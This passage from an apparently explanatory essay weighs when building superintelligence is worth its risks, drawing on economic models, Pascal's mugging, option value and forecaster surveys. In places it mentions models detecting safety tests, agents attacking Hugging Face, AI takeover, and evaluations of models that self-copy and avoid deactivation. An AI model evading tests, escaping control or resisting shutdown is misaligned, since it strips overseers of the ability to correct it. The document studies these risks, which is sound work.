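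All these inputs are guesses, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little good. A large budget is therefore justified only if there are also good projects to fund.

The calculation counts only people now alive. Someone who wants to build superintelligence and is 99 percent sure it will not kill everyone could therefore agree with a much more worried person on a large safety budget.

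### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Let F be the value of those later lives, and suppose for now that they would go equally well with or without superintelligence. F then belongs to both abundance and the present course, and the threshold becomes

(A − N) / (A + F − C)

If abundance is worth 2, the present 1 and extinction 0, the threshold is 50 percent when F is 0 and 1 percent when F is 98. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the philosopher Dylan Balfour uses an estimate that ten quadrillion people could live before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, more than a million times the present population. If each of them counted as much as a person alive today, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would outweigh benefits that went only to people now living.

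But superintelligence might benefit future people too. If it doubled the value of every future life as well as every present one, abundance would be worth twice the alternative no matter how many people there were, and the threshold would return to 50 percent. Jones reaches the same figure for a world where the same number of people are born each year and everyone lives twice as long.

In Jones's main model, giving the future more weight can move the threshold either way. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption but no increase in lifespan, it lowers the threshold from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the threshold from 30 to 91 percent. The 91 percent figure depends on births continuing at the same rate, so that the population grows as people live longer.

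Counting future generations lowers the probability of catastrophe needed to outweigh abundance only if those generations would do nearly as well without superintelligence. The threshold falls most for someone who expects people to cure disease and escape poverty eventually by slower means, because building superintelligence soon would then bring the benefits forward by a century or so while putting everything after that at risk. Someone who thinks only superintelligence could ever do these things has much less reason to refuse it.

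Discounting has nearly the same effect as leaving future generations out of the calculation. At 3 percent a year, a year of life 196 years from now counts 0.28 percent as much as a year of life today. Growiec and Prettner's planner would therefore refuse a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction but accept AI that was certain to kill everyone 196 years after taking over, though few people would choose that for their descendants.

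The person-affecting view sets F at zero on principle. Its supporters argue that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that a person who never exists loses nothing. On this view the threshold can be as high as 97 percent, the figure from the simplest calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Critics reply that the view gives no reason to prefer a flourishing future to an empty one, apart from the wishes of people now alive. Many positions lie in between. Jones, for example, adds a group of future people the size of today's population, each with twice as much life ahead as the average adult now, and the best level of safety spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of output.

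### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The probability of catastrophe needed to outweigh abundance falls towards zero as the catastrophe gets worse. If not building were worth 1, abundance 2 and catastrophe minus a trillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe would be enough to rule out building. Someone could then be almost certain that the argument for catastrophe was wrong and still have to decide against building.

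*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a reason to distrust this kind of reasoning. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver it. The mugger then claims magical powers and gets Pascal to agree that there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that he would keep any promise, however generous. Once Pascal has agreed, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal and the expected return is 100 happy days, so he hands it over.

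Pascal's mistake was arguably to assign the same probability to every promise, whatever its size. If the probability of delivery fell as fast as the promises grew, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. But any particular rate is hard to justify, and such a rule may assign too low a probability to some strange claims.

Balfour's version replaces magic with human extinction. A stranger in a pub tells a customer that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine maker in business and so stop a plague that would kill everyone. The customer thinks there is only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that this is true, but ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, so buying the pint saves ten lives on average. By the same reasoning, the customer would have to choose a grocery store based on which route made him less likely to collide with a diplomat who was on the way to prevent a nuclear war.

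Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any rule for ignoring such long shots has unwelcome consequences. Someone certain of a large benefit could give up 1 percent of the chance of getting it in return for a benefit a thousand times larger. That looks like an improvement, and so does repeating the trade. After about 690 such trades, the chance of getting anything is one in a thousand, and after 690 more it is one in a million. There are three ways to respond.

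- A reckless theory accepts every trade, and so gives up a certain benefit for a minute chance of an enormous one.
- A timid theory refuses one of the trades, and so passes up a vastly larger benefit to avoid a slightly smaller chance of success.
- A non-transitive theory accepts that each gamble is better than the one before, but denies that the last is better than the first.

If a model puts an upper limit on the value of consumption, even a small risk of extinction can outweigh very large economic gains. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with a risk aversion of 2 turns down permanent growth of 30 percent a year to avoid a one-in-87,000 chance of extinction.

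The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless response, which philosophers also call fanaticism. One of his arguments is the Indology argument, which *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let a choice about the future depend on how well life went in ancient India. The choice cannot affect ancient Indians, but their happiness changes the total value of the world, and so may change how much a further gain adds to it. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that anyone should have to study Indian history before deciding whether to take a gamble today. This is a real drawback of rejecting fanaticism, but many people will find it easier to accept than handing over the wallet.

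Nobody has to solve this puzzle before deciding about superintelligence. In his November 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and people routinely take precautions against much smaller dangers. The puzzle matters only to someone who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible but would oppose building superintelligence solely because so much is at stake.

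The possible gain and the possible loss are both vast, and the threshold depends on how they compare, not on the size of the loss alone. If abundance were worth plus a trillion and catastrophe minus a trillion, the threshold would be about 50 percent. Russell's definition of fanaticism covers tiny chances of enormous good as well as of extreme disaster. A fanatic who opposed superintelligence because it might cause endless suffering would therefore also have to consider the chance that it would prevent even more.

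In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman raised a related problem about climate change with his "dismal theorem". People have little data on extreme disasters, so the probabilities they assign may fall only slowly as the disasters get worse. Suppose each step up in severity makes the outcome ten times as bad but only five times less likely. Each step then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, so the total is infinite. In Weitzman's model, people would give up almost everything they had to make such disasters slightly less likely.

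William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the probabilities of worse outcomes fall slowly enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under those conditions, people should also pay unlimited sums to remove a minute chance of an asteroid strike, and nobody does. His reply is convincing for extinction, because a person who dies loses everything they have but no more than that. Even counting future generations, the loss is huge but finite. Weitzman's result has more force for outcomes worse than extinction, if there is no limit to how bad they could be.

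### Deciding without a reliable probability

Comparing p with a threshold requires an estimate of p. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has an estimate good enough for governments to act on. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. There is no comparable record or theory for superintelligent AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement, and those of informed people differ at least a hundredfold.

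A good track record doesn't show whose judgement to trust either, because someone who always exaggerates very small risks can look excellent for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the perfect forecaster was better.

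The decision may also depend heavily on the exact probability of extinction. In a simpler model, Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year for as long as people use it, and that each year of use carries a fixed risk of extinction. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a yearly risk of 1 percent is as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent growth from AI. A risk of 2 percent is as bad as losing 12 percent, which is more. With a risk aversion of 1, the best policy at the lower risk is to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. At the higher risk, the best policy is to stop immediately. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

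Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an estimate of 10 percent is not a measurement. But people still have to choose, and even if they refuse to name a probability, they act as if the risk were below the threshold when they build superintelligence and above it when they forbid it.

Decision rules that don't use probabilities tend to imply one anyway. One such rule is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. If the world without superintelligence is reasonably safe, this rule always forbids building, as if catastrophe were certain. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret. Someone who builds might regret losing N − C, and someone who refuses might regret missing A − N, so this rule favours building when A − N is larger. That is the same as assuming a 50 percent risk of catastrophe.

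Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk and help even if it is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because governments shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle doesn't clearly favour developers, because building superintelligence exposes everyone to a danger on the basis of another contested belief, that the danger is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions to increase the risk. A reader commented that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would have this effect, and that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

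If no single estimate of the risk is reliable, a range can sometimes be enough to decide. Someone who can say only that the risk is between 1 and 20 percent can still favour building if their threshold is 50 percent, or oppose it if their threshold is 0.5 percent. If their threshold is 9 percent, the range is too wide to decide, and they may do better to learn more before choosing.

The range must also cover the probability that is relevant to the decision. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but this would be a terrible reason to stop preparing to deflect one. Likewise, if an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe is low because it assumes developers are careful, it gives them no reason to stop being careful.

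Many decisions depend only on how much a measure would reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by one chance in 100,000 is worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion nationally. Estimating that reduction also requires a judgement about probability, but a more manageable one. Engineers can test whether a safeguard stops an AI system from copying itself or breaking into other computers, even if they disagree about whether the total risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

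## What the difference between recoverable and irreversible outcomes adds

The threshold formula compares building superintelligence with never building it, but people can also wait and decide later. Waiting is worth more when a mistake would be permanent, because people who wait can still refuse to build a dangerous system that they might be unable to undo once it was built.

### The option value of waiting

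Economists first analyzed this difference in decisions about wild land. If people leave a valley alone this year, they can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but they can't make a flooded valley wild again. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when people may later learn what the land is worth, developing it now has a hidden drawback, because they lose the chance to use that knowledge.

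Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that abundance has a value of 100, present life 40 and catastrophe 0, and that building superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. People can build now or wait for the result of a safety test. If abundance follows, waiting reduces its value by 5 because the benefits arrive later.

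- Building now is worth 80, which is an 80 percent chance of 100.
- Waiting for a perfect test is worth 84. There is an 80 percent chance that the system passes and people get 95, and a 20 percent chance that it fails and they keep their present life.
- Waiting for a useless test is worth 76. People learn nothing, build anyway, and have an 80 percent chance of 95.

The perfect test is therefore worth 8 more than the useless one. Waiting reduces the expected value by 4, so the test has to provide at least half of that 8. If it never rejects a safe system, it must catch more than half of the dangerous ones. Today's tests, which models often detect, probably could not do this for a superintelligence.

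Someone who made the mistake Henry described would look only at the project's average value, 80 today and 76 later, and build today.

Now suppose that failure is recoverable and returns people to their present life. Building now is then worth 88, while waiting for a test is worth 84 even if the test is perfect, so people would do better to build at once and see what happens.

The chance of failure is 20 percent whether the failure is recoverable or irreversible. Irreversibility changes what people should do, but it doesn't make abundance less likely. It is a reason to wait only if people would learn something or the system would become safer in the meantime.

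Many failures fall between these two cases. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on whether the effects would fade by themselves and whether people could undo them. If people could recover from half of all failures, building now would be worth 84, the same as waiting for a perfect test. Evidence that people could shut down and replace a misaligned superintelligence would therefore be a reason to build sooner, even if it left the chance of misalignment unchanged.

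Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard against dangerous technology was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is good advice as long as people can still make further decisions after any wrong one.

### What waiting has to teach

According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on environmental decisions, people gain nothing by delaying if they cannot learn what they don't know. If they can, the size of the gain is an empirical question. For superintelligence, the gain depends on how great the danger is and how good the test is. The table keeps the values from the example but varies the chance of catastrophe.

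| Chance of catastrophe | Value of building now | Value of waiting for a perfect test | Share of dangerous systems the test must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 92 | waiting never pays |
| 10% | 90 | 89.5 | waiting never pays |
| 20% | 80 | 84 | 50% |
| 40% | 60 | 73 | 19% |
| 60% | 40 | 62 | 8% |

Never building is worth 40, so building now is better if the risk is below 60 percent. But waiting for a perfect test is better than building now if the risk is above about 11 percent. Between those two figures, superintelligence is worth building, but it is better to wait for the test than to build it today.

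A fairly modest warning can therefore change the decision. Someone whose estimate rises from 5 to 17 percent is still far below the 60 percent at which they would give up on superintelligence. But with these values, they should now wait if a test is coming that would catch at least about 61 percent of dangerous systems.

The value of waiting for a safety test also depends on how often it rejects safe systems, because a test that rejected every system would catch all the dangerous ones but amount to a ban. Suppose a test catches every dangerous system but also rejects some safe ones, and people never build a system it rejects. At a 20 percent risk, waiting for this test is better than building now only if it rejects fewer than one in 11 safe systems.

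The wait must also be short enough. If each year of delay subtracts another 5, a perfect test is worth waiting for only if it is available within two years.

Waiting could help even without a test, if safety research made the system less dangerous in the meantime. In the example, losing 5 to a delay is worthwhile if the delay cuts the risk from 20 percent to below about 16 percent.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

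Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result holds most simply for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a road. How fast to develop AI and how widely to use it are matters of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in such choices more often than economists had recognised, but that it can fail to do so when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time.

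*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

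In their main illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half of the industries using the technology cannot stop using it, and they suffer damage worth one to five times what they produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still coming falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

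The best policy is to adopt the technology very slowly. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

A better technology should spread more slowly, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of it. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first industries should adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18. But after 40 years only about 30 percent of industries should be using it, compared with 78 percent for the slower one.

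The greater the benefits people expect from superintelligence, the more patient they may need to be about adopting it. This holds only if the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities and exceeds its benefits. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The model also does not provide a timetable for superintelligence, because it assumes growth below 4 percent a year.

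Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harm at the same rate however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use.

Suppose an AI product brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 4 a year. If people could never find out whether it was harmful, they should use it only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. But if a year of full use would reveal any harm and people could then stop, they should try it if the chance was below 40 percent. At 30 percent, for example, they would lose 0.2 on average in the first year but gain 0.7 on average in the second, because they would continue only if the product was safe.

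Gans finds that when people can't withdraw the product, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and some pessimists bolder. Suppose wider use makes harm more likely to show up. With the same benefit and damage, someone who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent would adopt the product everywhere if they could learn nothing, but should start with about two-thirds of the market if they can learn. Someone who puts it at 28 percent would reject the product if they could learn nothing, but should start with about 43 percent of the market if they can.

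Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. Researchers can't easily learn in a laboratory how chatbots will affect schools, for example, and if the effects are bad, people will still be there to respond. In such cases, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* in *Economic Policy*, the argument for precaution is "turned on its head" because faster adoption reveals harms sooner.

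This reasoning doesn't extend to a superintelligence that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to withdraw it. Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the first try implies that people would have to learn about such a system beforehand, from research and from using weaker systems.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In its model, a company can expand a technology, which teaches people about it but can't be undone, or keep it at its present scale while more information arrives. The company may know more than the regulator. It is also keener to expand than is best for society, because it doesn't bear all of the harm or gets more than its share of the gains.

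Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guarantee against the worst case. The limit caps the technology's scale at each date, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

1. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the company itself and had only its own information.
2. The company may go more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it has learned something worrying or expects to learn more soon.
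3. Since the company is keener to expand than society is, a reason good enough to slow it down should be good enough for society too. The regulator can therefore leave it alone below the cap.

They also prove that this is the only policy with the same guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. This is an advantage over a fixed-length pause, which ends on schedule even if no one has learned anything.

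The proof assumes that the regulator can estimate the danger sensibly and enforce the cap. It also assumes that the company learns at least as much as the regulator, which seems plausible for the companies that build the most advanced AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

The novelist Samuel Butler raised a similar concern in 1872. In a passage Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, he asks whether people should watch the rapid progress of machines and see it "checked while we can still check it". Butler wanted to destroy the more advanced machines, while Koh and Sanguanmoo want to keep learning about them.

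They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack doesn't refute their view, since it did little damage and researchers learned from it. But a good outcome is only weak evidence that a risk was worth taking. If going ahead in 2023 had carried a 20 percent risk of disaster, it would still have had an 80 percent chance of turning out well.

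### How much safety a short delay could buy

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies delay that makes AI safer. Gan asks whether a government could guarantee both that the danger will stay below a ceiling every month and that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late. The government might want the second guarantee to prevent a rival country from overtaking it.

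The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them judgments rather than estimates. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk that people permanently lose control.

The ceiling is about 5 percent a month for three companies together. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the normal 18 plus a year. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the reduction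 would take about 34 months and the government would have to break one of its promises.

Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its normal development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can then keep its normal pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Customers would get no service until the 30 months were over. The table compares outcomes for different levels of productivity.

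| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Below 57% | No policy can keep both promises |
| Between 57% and 69% | Unknown |
| 69% | Gan's plan keeps both, with an 8% risk of catastrophe, and costs customers 13% of the value of five years' services |
| 100% | The same plan leaves a 2% risk, while a cheaper one leaves 8% and costs 4.1% |

The result depends almost entirely on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. This figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that a system of strict safety reviews would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent.

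If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could do harm, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer. One proposal, to limit the computing power companies can use to improve their models, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A one-year pause at the very start would lower it by 4.7 points, because the company would have more computing power afterwards and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. But that benefit would disappear if such rapid progress were itself dangerous enough.

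Gan's results also bear on when to slow down. Amodei and Bostrom both think time is more useful once developers have more capable systems. In Gan's basic scenario, the best time for a year's pause is at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If the most advanced models made safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned early became useless, the best time would be about nine months later. Even then, waiting would lower the risk only slightly, from 30 to 27 percent.

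A monthly ceiling on risk is also less protective than it sounds. A risk of about 5 percent a month compounds to 77 percent over 30 months. The total risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time. Outside assessors would have to judge the risk each month without any instrument that could measure it.

These figures depend on many assumptions, but they help identify evidence worth looking for. If researchers found that safety research quickly made AI less dangerous, and that the improvements carried over to stronger models, a short delay would be much easier to justify. If they found that it achieved little, a short delay would be less useful, and people would have to accept more risk, wait much longer or decide not to build superintelligence at all.

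### Whether precaution forbids everything

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) uses option value to argue that when a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the present situation while new information arrives.

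In the worked example, the premium is the value lost by delaying. People should be willing to give up as much as 10 units of the value of abundance to wait for a perfect test, which is twice what they would lose by waiting, but they should give up nothing to wait for a useless one.

Sunstein's second principle is to take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for it. People sometimes underestimate how much even an unlikely catastrophic loss matters. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is.

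The first two grounds are reasons to weigh catastrophe properly, and someone who compares its probability with a threshold can accept both. But the third supports choosing by the worst case alone, which usually rules out building superintelligence.

Precaution can also be a reason to build superintelligence. Sunstein points out that there are risks on every side, so a universal rule of precaution would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all". Superintelligence might kill everyone, but it might also prevent an engineered disease from doing so. The worst case is then extinction whether people build it or not, so comparing only worst cases gives no reason to prefer either option.

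This objection is weaker against the principle of irreversible harm, because people can compare how many choices each option leaves open and what they must give up to keep them. But they still need to say what counts as irreversible. Another of Sunstein's papers, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only forwards. It discusses two narrower meanings. A harm may be irreversible because it takes away people's flexibility, or because it destroys something so distinctive that nothing else can make up for it.

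### Which costs of delay are final

The deaths of people whom superintelligence might have saved are irreversible in the second sense, because nothing can replace a person. But the survivors could still change their minds and build superintelligence, whereas extinction would kill everyone and end all such choices. Deaths during a delay therefore count against waiting, and on a person-affecting view they could outweigh the reasons for it.

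A country that delays might also lose its lead. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Countries often recover from losing a technological lead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space, but the United States landed the first people on the Moon.

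Superintelligence could be different, because a rival might use it to stop anyone else from building one and to rule without opposition. Most people would then lose their freedom for good, unless the human rulers reformed or fell out with one another. For this to happen, the rival would have to build superintelligence first, control it and choose to use it this way. If the rival couldn't control it, the result might be the catastrophe that the delay was supposed to prevent.

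People can repeal a ban on superintelligence as long as they still govern themselves. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. A ban on superintelligence might be harder to end, because enforcing it could require lasting control over computer chips, and the officials in charge might not want to give up that power. Even if the ban lasted a century, people would lose a century of benefits but could still choose to build superintelligence afterward.

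A ban that never ended would rule out the abundance superintelligence could bring, as extinction would, but people would go on living much as they do now, or better if other technologies improved. In the worked example, that outcome is worth 40 and extinction is worth 0. Someone who cares most about what humanity could eventually become will see a smaller difference in value between the two than someone who cares mainly about the lives people actually lead.

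A delay could also lead to extinction if people lost control during the explosive progress that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has the same worry about computing power left unused under an international agreement.

Waiting for a perfect test is worth 84, compared with 80 for building now. The next table shows how likely each of these outcomes would have to be to cancel that advantage. The figures are based on an assumed value of 20 for permanent rule by a hostile rival, about halfway between extinction and present life.

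| Final outcome that waiting might cause | Value | Chance that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after a rushed restart | 0 | 4.8% |
| Permanent rule by a hostile rival | 20 | 6.3% |
| A ban that never ends | 40 | 9.1% |

Only the risk that waiting adds should count against waiting. For example, someone who fears a rival's victory should ask how much more likely a delay makes permanent tyranny overall, because building immediately could also lead to permanent rule by whoever controlled the first superintelligence.

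These chances are small enough that a badly designed delay could be worse than none. If the test caught only three-quarters of dangerous systems, waiting would be worth 82, and a 2.4 percent chance that the delay caused extinction would cancel its advantage over building now. For someone who puts the original danger at 40 percent, waiting for a perfect test is worth 73 compared with 60 for building now, so the delay would need about an 18 percent chance of causing extinction to make building now the better choice.

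## What forecasters said would change their minds

Waiting for evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence would change what people do. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked people who disagreed sharply about AI what would change their forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together to find the observations that would bring their views closer together.

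### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

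Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The study defined this narrowly as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below a million. The definition would not cover AI taking permanent control of billions of living people.

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so that news may have lowered the forecasts more than the sceptics' arguments did.

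Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why the gap stayed so wide. In a closing survey, each group's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. Disagreement commonly persists when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried such collaboration, found that about 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said it was complicated.

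FRI chose these people because they disagreed. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in an earlier FRI tournament. FRI expected the concerned group to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent, and recruited them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how far informed people in general disagree. The sceptics had also already met and rejected many of the arguments, which made them harder to persuade than newcomers. With only 11 people in each group, one or two different recruits could have changed a median noticeably.

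### What a crux is worth

The participants looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change a forecast for 2100. They and the researchers suggested about 250 and made forecasts on a few dozen. For each one, a participant estimated the chance that an event would happen and the chance of catastrophe if it did. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen, since the two forecasts of catastrophe, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the participant's current forecast.

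Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person at 25 percent. There is a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event that would take this person down to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't happen, they go up to 29.7 percent. The value of the crux is

P(C) × D(p if C) + P(not C) × D(p if not C)

where C is the event and D measures how far a new forecast p is from the present forecast q:

D(p) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

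D is how much the person should expect their score to improve by changing their forecast, under a rule that scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecast doesn't change. With natural logarithms, D is 0.123 for the fall to 6.2 percent and 0.006 for the rise to 29.7 percent. Weighting these by 20 and 80 percent gives the crux a value of 0.029. That is about 5 percent of the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is 0.562.

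At least half of the concerned forecasters had a question worth that much to them, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth nearly 10 percent. Answers to these questions would be useful, but they would leave most of each person's uncertainty in place.

An alarming event can be a poor crux if nobody expects it. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast from 0.1 to 1.3 percent if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. But they gave this only about a 0.25 percent chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

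### What would move each group

The table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe if an event happens by 2030 and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 24% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
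| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 24% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply defer to it. That still leaves open what the evidence would be.

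Apart from this, the concerned forecasters cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of new technologies that could kill everyone or of real AI systems seeking power. Some popular topics made no difference to the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year and whether the government would require tests before companies released AI systems.

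The mathematical question was settled in 2026, when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which were among those the question covered. The concerned had put the chance of such a result by 2030 at 10 percent and the sceptics at 20 percent, so it surprised both groups. By their own account, it should hardly affect their forecasts of catastrophe.

One question with a later deadline, whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, bears directly on the abundance view. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 percent chance and the median sceptic 2 percent. Participants disagreed about whether such a boom would be evidence that superintelligence is safe. Ten of the 22 said it would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very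 powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

People were also unreliable judges of what would change their minds. When the concerned spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median forecast if the disasters happened was 37 percent. When they spent about an hour on a nearly identical question, it was 17 percent, which was lower than their forecast if the disasters did not happen. Many of the concerned also said that particular policies would barely change their forecasts, yet several said they changed their forecasts during the study because of attention from policymakers. The figures in the table are best read as rough guides to what each group finds relevant.

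### The best shared question

The question that did the most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could acquire resources, make workable plans to copy themselves, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment.

Rosenberg and colleagues show its effect on two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

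| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present forecast of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

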